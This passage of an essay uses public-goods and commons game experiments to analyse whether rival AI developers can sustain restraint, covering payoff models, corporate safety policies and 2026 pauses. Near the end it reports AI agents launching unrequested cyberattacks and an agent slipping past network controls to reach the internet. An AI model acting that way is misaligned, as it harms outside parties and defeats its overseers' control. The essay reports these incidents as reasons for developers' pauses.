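- group members had to reach a joint decision;
- participants could communicate freely;
- the conflict of interest was severe;
- the opponent was free to choose or always cooperated, compared with one who reciprocated.

The last result suggests that groups cooperate more when they expect others to reciprocate. The result for communication seems odd given so much evidence that talking helps. This may be because talking makes two individuals cooperate more with each other, so groups look less cooperative by comparison.

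Groups can do better than individuals when the game gives them a way to control free-riding. In *The Individual-Team Discontinuity Effect on Institutional Choices*, Kamei and Tabero (2022) had individuals and small teams play a repeated public goods game. Team members talked before each decision. Players voted on whether to punish each other directly or have a formal system of fines. If they chose the formal system, they also voted on the size of the fines.

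Individuals usually voted for fines too small to make free-riding unprofitable, while teams voted for effective fines more than half the time. Team members must have changed each other's minds, because a majority vote on their existing opinions would have exaggerated the more common view, which was to favour small fines. For example, if 40% of individuals favoured an effective fine and teams of three decided by majority without discussion, only about 35% of teams would support one.

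Teams that chose direct punishment punished low contributors more often than individuals did, so a smaller share of their punishment fell on high contributors. Tabero (2023), in *Deliberation, Democracy, and Mechanisms for Cooperation*, compares this with a 2018 experiment by Heike Auerswald and colleagues, in which team members voted on punishment without talking. Those teams contributed more than individuals but punished less.

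Playing against the same opponents also helps sustain cooperation. Kamei (2019), in *Power of Joint Decision-Making in a Finitely-Repeated Dilemma*, found that pairs who decided together kept cooperation high when they faced the same opponents throughout, while cooperation among individuals steadily declined. When pairs met new opponents every round, their contributions fell quickly.

These results are compatible with Wildschut and colleagues' review if teams are simply better than individuals at working out which choice earns them the most. A team that meets a stranger only once earns more by exploiting him, but a team that expects fines, or expects to meet the same opponent again, can see that exploiting him would reduce its earnings. Better reasoning would then increase cooperation only where the rules or the relationship already reward it. The experiments did not compare all of these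 conditions directly, so this explanation is still a guess.

### Executives and diplomats

People who run organisations might be more selfish than students, or better at spotting an advantage. Ernst Fehr and John List tested this in a 2004 study that compared chief executives in Costa Rica with students in a trust game. In this game, one player sends money to another, the experimenters increase the amount, and the second player decides how much to return. The sender gains from sending money only if the second player is trustworthy.

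The executives sent and returned more than the students, so together they earned more. In some games, the sender could threaten to fine the other player for returning too little. Both executives and students returned less when they faced this threat, and returned the most when the sender could have made it but chose not to. Most senders in both groups threatened a fine anyway, although executives did so less often. This resembles the crowding out in Colombia and suggests that it also affects experienced managers.

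In 2014, Brad LeVeck and colleagues studied 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. The leaders played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. A purely selfish player would accept any offer above zero. The leaders were more likely to reject low offers than students or members of the public were, and more experienced leaders tended to demand more.

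The executives cooperated more than students, while the policy and business leaders were more likely to turn down a deal that gave them a small share. Rejecting such a deal is a form of costly punishment. The threat of it may lead to fairer offers, but experienced negotiators may also refuse an agreement that would benefit both sides.

Neither study shows whether leadership changes people or certain kinds of people become leaders. The participants also played for themselves, with no shareholders or voters to answer to. An executive who trusts a stranger with her own money might be more cautious with her company's, especially if she has to persuade a board first.

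### Language models as players

Researchers now run commons games with AI language models as the players. In GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, several copies of a model fish from the same lake, discuss how much to take and then choose their catches. Most models soon destroyed the stock. Even the best model sustained the stock in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication was critical to the successes.

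Later studies found that models trained to reason at length before answering can cooperate less than simpler ones. In 2025 David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let models choose between groups with and without sanctions, as Gürerk and colleagues had done with people. Some conventional models kept cooperation high, while OpenAI's o1 series of reasoning models struggled to cooperate. The same year, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado tested several models in six games of cooperation and punishment and found that the reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to punish free-riders. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

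The reasoning models may have accounted for the gain from free-riding in a single round without giving enough weight to its later effect on the group. If so, they resemble the teams that cooperate only when the rules reward it. But a model's choices can depend on how researchers word the task, and its training data may have included descriptions of these well-known games. Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies with much more capable ones, which may play differently.

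These experiments matter most for systems in which many AI agents share a budget, a network or another limited resource. We can learn very little from them about the companies that build the models. A company's managers and investors decide how it treats its rivals, and they face laws, competitors and financial pressures that the games leave out. Whether a model cooperates or free-rides in a simulated fishery is therefore no evidence of whether its developer would keep an agreement.

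## Are AI developers playing a game of this kind?

An advanced AI developer can get ahead of its rivals by training a more powerful model sooner or by cutting its safety tests short. If this makes a disaster more likely, its rivals and everyone else bear part of the risk. Restraint means skipping or delaying such a step. This is comparable to a fishing crew taking less than it could only if developers also share something that each can use up or fail to support.

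### What would the developers share?

Safety from a common disaster is a public good. When other companies test carefully, they also protect a company that skips its own tests.

Public trust works more like a fish stock. An accident at one company can make customers and governments wary of the whole industry, while the company that hurried keeps whatever it gained. The time left to prepare for powerful AI is also like a stock, because safety research adds to it and each advance uses some of it up. But every boat's catch depletes a fishery, whereas most of the danger from AI may come from the most advanced system. If so, a company that is only catching up uses little of that time, and restraint matters most for the leader.

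Developers also compete for a lead that only one of them can hold, so their situation is partly a contest, like the raffle between two groups. A company that contributes to safety, a public good, may lose the contest by doing so.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe how this could lead to a "race to the bottom". One company spends less on safety in order to move faster, and the others do the same to keep up. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier systems. The three, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, suggest that drug companies mostly avoid this because regulation, liability and customers penalize them for unsafe products. They also acknowledge that being first may not be worth much, since later companies can learn from a leader's research, which would give developers less reason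 to race.

Cooperation between rivals isn't always good for the public. Companies in a price war would all earn more if they stopped undercutting each other, but their customers would pay higher prices. Askell and colleagues therefore want companies to cooperate on safety while still competing in other ways.

Some researchers have applied Ostrom's work to AI, but not always to this problem. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the shared resource is a body of data, a trained model or an allocation of computing power, which people can pool and govern together without any rival holding back. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) is closer to this problem because it treats eight features that Ostrom found in lasting commons institutions, such as clear boundaries, monitoring and graduated sanctions, as ways to limit destructive competition within a group. Those features describe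 institutions that already work, so they don't explain why rivals would set one up.

### Two developers and one shared risk

Suppose two developers each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Now suppose that any racing, by either developer or both, exposes both to a disaster with an expected cost of L. One developer's payoffs are then:

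| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 3 | 1 − L |
| Developer races | 4 − L | 2 − L |

When L exceeds 1, restraint is the better choice if the rival also shows restraint, but racing is still better by 1 if the rival races, however large L is. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both Nash equilibria, so each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Restraint is better on average if the developer thinks the chance of its rival showing restraint is above 1/L, which is 80% when L is 1.25 and 25% when L is 4.

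Which game the developers think they are playing therefore depends on their beliefs about risk. A company that thinks L is 0.5 will race even if it fully trusts its rival, while a company that thinks L is 4 needs only a little trust to hold back. Two companies that disagree about L may misread each other, since the cautious one cannot assume that its rival sees any reason to hold back.

Several recent analyses have the same structure, although they mostly concern countries. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to overpower a rival's armed forces should also expect it to be extremely dangerous if its makers lose control. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back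 and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will too. They conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could make an agreement possible.

In the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the best reply to a rival's restraint depends on the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint is the best reply once that chance exceeds 10%. One commenter objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to save him from ageing and death might value winning much more, which would raise the threshold.

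Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous shared risk may not stop a race that has already begun. Each developer would suffer the disaster whether it or its rival caused it, so the loss lowers the payoffs from racing and restraint equally and doesn't affect the choice. In the table above, a developer facing a racing rival would choose 2 − L over 1 − L even if L were 100. Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in a 2025 model that restraint could be stable, which Tan attributes to their modeling the choice before the race began.

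Tan's argument is weaker if a second racer makes disaster more likely. Suppose each racer adds its own expected cost of L, so that two racers cost everyone 2L. A developer facing a racing rival then gets 2 − 2L by racing and 1 − L by restraining, so restraint is better whenever L exceeds 1. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that a rival's behaviour is fixed, which is that racing makes opponents more likely to race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can.)

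The developers may also be in different positions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) compares a country that is ahead with one that is behind, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two are nearly level and do not fear catastrophe enough to hold back, both race. When one has a clear lead, it may prefer to pause, while the other sees a chance to overtake it. In the model, moderate uncertainty about who could win makes pausing more attractive, whereas uncertainty about a disaster threshold destroyed cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment.

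### Will there be another round?

Developers make many decisions over the years, so one that breaks an agreement may pay for it later. To see when this is enough to sustain restraint, set L back to 0 and suppose that a single breach ends cooperation for good. A developer that races while its rival restrains gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. In every later round both race, so it gets 2 instead of 3, a loss of 1. If the chance of another round is always d, the expected number of later rounds is d/(1 − d). The expected loss is at least as large as the gain when:

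d/(1 − d) ≥ 1, or d ≥ 1/2

Developers can therefore sustain restraint only if the chance of another round is at least one half. Even then, it is still an equilibrium for all of them to race, so they have to trust each other to hold back.

This incentive is weaker if developers expect the race to end soon, because they have little future cooperation to lose. If they know which round will be the last, the backward reasoning from the public goods game applies and selfish developers race from the start. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once. They also note that the race may never end, with companies trying to stay ahead year after year, which would make later cooperation more valuable.

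A lasting lead also weakens the incentive to cooperate. Suppose a developer breaks the agreement and gets so far ahead that it still earns 3 a round after its rival starts racing. It then loses nothing by ending cooperation, so it won't be deterred however likely future rounds are. The same forum post quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that a country can answer a nuclear attack with its own missiles but can't build a superintelligence in reply to one that is already working.

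Secrecy also makes restraint harder. If the rival doesn't notice the breach for several rounds, the developer earns 4 in each of them before the losses begin. If the rival takes k rounds to respond, the condition for restraint becomes dᵏ ≥ 1/2.

| Rounds before the rival responds | Lowest chance of another round that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 10 | 93% |

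*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar effect in a more detailed model. Two companies can change their development speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster would end both companies' profits. The companies can race at full speed or "pace" themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

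The outcome depends on the risk from racing, the speed of safety research and how capability affects profit. Safety research advances at a speed g, where 1 is the companies' top speed. A company's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. Pacing can be an equilibrium if the risk from racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing stops being one if the risk is above (1 − g)α. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Pacing cannot last if the risk is below 0.5, either outcome can occur between the two limits, and only pacing is an equilibrium above 1. Faster safety research lowers both limits, so if g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

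In the middle range of risk, the threat of a future race can keep both companies from racing. But if companies can hide new systems until release, this works only when the delay before release is short enough. At high risk, the leader has a reason to slow down even if its rival keeps racing, because a follower adds no danger until it catches up. This contradicts Tan's conclusion because the two models make different assumptions about what one company's pause can achieve.

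Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' own lost profits as the cost of disaster. Companies that also cared about harm to the public would find it easier to hold back.

### More rivals, and what they know about each other

An older model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's (2013) *Racing to the Precipice*, treats AI development as a contest whose winner may cause a disaster. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. Teams also have a level of "enmity", which is how bad they consider a rival's success relative to a disaster. At full enmity they consider it equally bad, and at half enmity half as bad.

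The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas for a case where the range of possible capabilities is as wide as the range of safety levels.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
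| 5 teams, half enmity | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams and more hostility both raise the risk. Surprisingly, so does knowledge of capabilities, compared with complete ignorance. Each team chooses its safety level only once, so a team that learns its rival is close behind can only respond by taking more risk. Fudenberg and Koh find that openness helps, but the companies in their model can watch each other and react, which gives each a reason not to cheat.

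*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing an industry's resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain number, the companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The equilibrium in Ostrom's resource game got worse with more users for a similar reason. Each user bore a smaller share of the damage they caused.

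Safety and speed do not always conflict in these models. In Han, Pereira and colleagues' (2019) *To regulate or not*, players who ignore safety develop faster but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. Players copy strategies that earn more, so those strategies spread. Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, so that the final prize matters much more than earnings along the way. If everyone is unsafe, the prize comes 1.5 times as quickly, which makes players better off on average unless the chance of a setback is above 33%. But an unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, so unsafe development spreads whenever the chance of a setback is below about 78%. The chance must therefore be between these two figures for players to end up racing when they would all be better off developing safely.

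In a long race, earnings along the way matter more, and safe players or players who copy their rival's last choice usually do better. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises later work by the same group, which found that sanctions on all unsafe development also hold back beneficial innovation when the risk is low. Sanctions tied to a voluntary commitment avoided this. However, these models measure welfare by the players' average payoff, so the case for speed could disappear if people outside the race bore much of the harm.

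### Experiments with human players

Researchers have run few controlled experiments on technology races in which speed adds to risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a game based on Han's model and analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Players in pairs acted as competing companies and chose safe or unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved them forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps, and unsafe choices also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from then on. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split them.

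A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90%. The table shows a player's average earnings over nine rounds, the expected length of the race.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice against a rival who is always safe |
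|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At 60% and 90% risk, players had much to gain from mutual safety, but a single unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who stayed safe throughout. Players often chose unsafe development at every level of risk, and no less often at 90% than at 60%. They seem to have chosen it somewhat more often at 10%, although one caption in the paper states the opposite. Their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices.

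The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. This resembles conditional cooperation, but the link was weaker in the analysis planned in advance and narrowly missed statistical significance there. The evidence that players took more risks when they fell behind is also weak, since the effect was significant in only some versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these results are exploratory and do not show that one player's move caused the next.

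Their players risked only their own earnings, so the experiment can't show whether a shared disaster would make rivals hold back. The researchers suggest testing next how much agreements, monitoring or a coordinated slowdown would help. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reran the game with AI language models as players and extended it to more than two companies. The models followed more extreme strategies than people did.

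Simulation games are more realistic but harder to learn from. In Intelligence Rising, which its designers began developing in 2018, participants represent governments or technology companies, at least four in all, racing to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws its lessons from structured questioning of three senior facilitators. They have seen many more situations than a two-choice game allows, but their impressions can't show how much any one rule, such as a chance to inspect a rival's laboratory, would change what players do.

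## Could reciprocity and trust hold rival AI developers to restraint?

In September 2026, the heads of four rival AI companies publicly agreed that their industry should slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for this in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published at 10 a.m. on September 12. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed it by 7 p.m. Nobody has run controlled experiments on companies like these, so commons games can only be used to forecast their behaviour by analogy. But the developers have now made enough promises, and OpenAI has paused often enough, to compare their behaviour with that of players in the laboratory.

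### Promises that set no limit

Ostrom's players agreed on how many tokens each would put into the shared resource, so everyone knew what would count as breaking the agreement. The company heads agreed on a general direction but not on a particular pace. Amodei described pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it, without halting training. Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Hassabis wrote that the details still needed work. Without a specified pace, there is little a developer could do that would clearly break the agreement, and its rivals can't tell whether it is complying.

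On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that asks the companies to accept four layers of checks, some by outside evaluators and boards acting independently. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, so in game theory terms it is cheap talk.

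Experiments give some reason to take unenforceable promises seriously, since most of the students in Amsterdam kept theirs. But they had promised a specific act to someone they had just met. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, players kept nearly all their pledges when they knew where the disaster threshold was, but few when it could be anywhere in a wide range. Developers don't know how capable a system can become before they lose control of it, so by analogy their pledges may be unreliable too.

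The companies' published safety frameworks are more specific. Companies published twelve of them after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024 (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that nine developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. However, each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes this fast, but it makes it harder for rivals to rely on a company's promises.

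### What competition law lets rivals agree

Talk helped most in the laboratory when players could settle on a joint plan. American companies that agree on one may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, regardless of the reasons for them, and weigh the benefits of most others against the harm to competition. The legal publication Lawfare warns that a pause in AI development could look like a detailed agreement among direct competitors about when to bring products to market. A pause is more likely to hold if it specifies when it starts, when it ends and who decides, but those details also make it look more like such an agreement.

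On September 18, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, but not to a company doing so on its own. Their complaint draws on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from competition law, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, implying that the companies wanted protection from competitors.

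Legal uncertainty also hampers more modest cooperation. Leading developers have had a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, since 2023. But the legal publication Just Security reports that the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers directly contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated models together in 2025, they used only models already released to the public. In February 2026 the US competition agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance for collaboration between competitors. It would replace guidance withdrawn at the end of the previous administration, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

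Companies can still watch and respond to each other without an agreement. In 1993 the US Supreme Court described silent coordination on prices as "not in itself unlawful", though it is unclear whether judges would see matching pauses in AI development the same way. The law therefore gives companies the most freedom to reciprocate when they don't talk, but laboratory groups that could not talk usually failed to sustain cooperation unless they could punish.

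### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some developers have written conditional cooperation into their safety policies. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promises to first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

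The last of these promises matters because most conditional cooperators in the laboratory gave slightly less than the others, and that small shortfall was enough to destroy cooperation over time. If every developer instead stayed slightly above its least careful rival, a careless company could pull the others down almost to its own level, but they could not push each other any lower. This protection depends on honest comparison, because a company that overrates its own safeguards could fall below that rival without realizing it.

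Anthropic has replaced an unconditional promise with conditional ones. Its earlier policy committed it to pause if it did not have the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

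Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem" in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now makes three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

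| Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence indicates that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence indicates that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying as needed |
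| Strong evidence indicates that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These commitments do not cover a close race against a careless rival, the case that worries people most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it does not promise to pause.

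The second commitment is fragile because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If each competitor independently has an 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all of them do is 51% with three competitors and 26% with six. One newcomer with poor safeguards could release Anthropic from the commitment, much as one known free-rider ends contributions among inequity-averse players.

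Critics think the change damaged trust in every developer's promises. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. One critic, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about the change, argued that if Anthropic had always meant its policy to depend on others, it could have said so from the start.

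There is still a reasonable case for the new version. Players in the collective-risk games kept their pledges when it was in their interest, so a modest promise that a company has reason to keep may be more useful than an ambitious one it will drop under pressure. But a rival that has seen Anthropic replace one promise may well expect it to replace another.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed its development twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first slowdown followed an incident in July, when a swarm of its agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI gave as its main reasons the incident and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

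OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. The company said the new security work caused great cost and delay. Its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

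The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to use a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the training run involved, then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. The pause ended on October 1, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

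There is no public sign that a rival paused its own training in response. Amodei wrote that every leading developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. But Anthropic offered outside evaluators access like that of its employees and did not stop training. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he still argued for a slower pace.

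The pauses are a poor test of reciprocity because the reasons OpenAI gave concerned its own safeguards, not its rivals' behaviour. They are better evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a disadvantage without waiting for others to do the same. Even so, a company whose agents have attacked outsiders has selfish reasons to stop and repair its controls. The second pause lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI launched a range of new products on September 29, before the pause ended.

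### Who can tell whether a developer is holding back?

Players in most public goods games saw exactly what everyone had contributed, but rival developers see each other's finished products and not the training runs behind them. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the acceleration.

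Readers of the public version could check only part of that reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying its release could help other developers speed up. The details that would reassure a rival AI developer may also help it catch up. Public goods games don't have this problem, because seeing that another player gave 12 tokens doesn't teach anyone how to free-ride.

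An outside evaluator can reduce this problem by examining the secret evidence and publishing only its conclusions. METR's work is some evidence that this helps, since METR also found that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. But rivals have to trust the evaluator, and a developer that can end the evaluator's access has some power over it. False accusations are also a risk. In the laboratory, they cancelled the benefits of punishment even when only 10% of signals were wrong.

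Slow monitoring is a bigger problem when AI development is faster. If developers take four months to discover and respond to a breach, a company that has doubled its speed of development can make twice as much progress in that time. A longer delay also made restraint harder to sustain in the simple repeated game described earlier. That result comes from a model, and nobody has measured how quickly real developers notice or respond to a breach.

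A developer's employees can also see things that outsiders cannot. Anthropic's policy requires it to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and to let staff report violations anonymously. It also bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns.

### What can one developer do to another?

Players in punishment games can pay a fee to reduce another player's earnings. A developer can't do this to a rival, but it can criticise the rival publicly, recruit its staff or refuse to cooperate with it.

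Amodei thinks recruitment already pushes rival developers to act more responsibly. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which developers compete to be responsible. His account is first-hand, but he has an interest in believing it, and he gives no figures that would let anyone check it.

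Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about its importance. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence other companies, so it encourages them to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices. Amodei acknowledges this tension.

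Staff can also punish a company by leaving. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei published his essay a few days later, though he attributed his change of mind to faster progress and the Hugging Face incident. Punishing a company by resigning has a drawback, because the people most likely to resign over safety are also the most likely to press for it from within.

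Withholding cooperation has a similar flaw. If developers stopped sharing safety research or warnings about security flaws with a careless rival, its systems would become more dangerous to everyone. Companies that jointly refused to deal with it might also break competition law. Public criticism is easier and lawful, and it resembles the mostly verbal punishment that Wiessner recorded among the Ju/'hoansi. But hunters who depend on each other for food have more reason to care about disapproval than a company whose customers want the most capable model.

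The same sanctions can hurt a developer that tries to be careful. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed a slowdown. A leader can gain from a slowdown that makes it harder for others to catch up, so the suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere.

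In the 16-city experiment, players who punished cooperators could see how much their targets had contributed. Critics of an AI company usually can't see its motives or its safety work, so they may attack a careful developer by mistake. A developer that discloses its failures also gives critics more to use against it than one that hides them. So far, most of the visible attacks on the slowdown have come from customers, commentators and officials. It is still only an analogy to say that a developer would punish a more careful rival as some players punished high contributors.

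### Laws that enforce disclosure

Governments have begun to act as outside enforcers, mostly by requiring developers to disclose more. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

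These state laws can help rivals see what a developer has promised and whether its systems have caused serious incidents, but they don't set a common pace. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than a millionth of the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September. Among the Colombian villagers, a quota backed by a weak penalty lost its effect within a few rounds. A large company may fear bad publicity and lawsuits more than the fine, so the comparison with the villagers is only suggestive.

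The European Union has stronger powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The United States and China have agreed on much less. In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Trump then said that the US would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). After they met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

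Anthropic relies on reciprocity more openly than any other developer, but it also thinks reciprocity needs an enforcer. Its policy says the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, now wants US legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

### Few rivals, but a prize worth cheating for

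The case for reciprocity is that there are few leading AI developers, and their heads know each other and expect to keep competing. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think such companies can cooperate on safety while competing in other ways. Fudenberg and Koh showed mathematically that the threat of a future race can keep two companies from racing now if each can detect a breach soon enough. Experiments support parts of this argument. In Zurich, groups whose members stayed the same contributed more than groups whose members changed. In Kamei's study, pairs who decided together kept cooperation high as long as they faced the same opponents. But the players in these experiments risked only small sums, and none could win the game permanently.

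Lawfare notes that participants in a pause would have huge incentives to defect and gain market power. Raising the stakes did not make people more selfish in experiments, but no experiment has used sums close to those AI developers face. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu. Organisations also make decisions in groups, and Wildschut and colleagues' review found that groups were generally more competitive than individuals.

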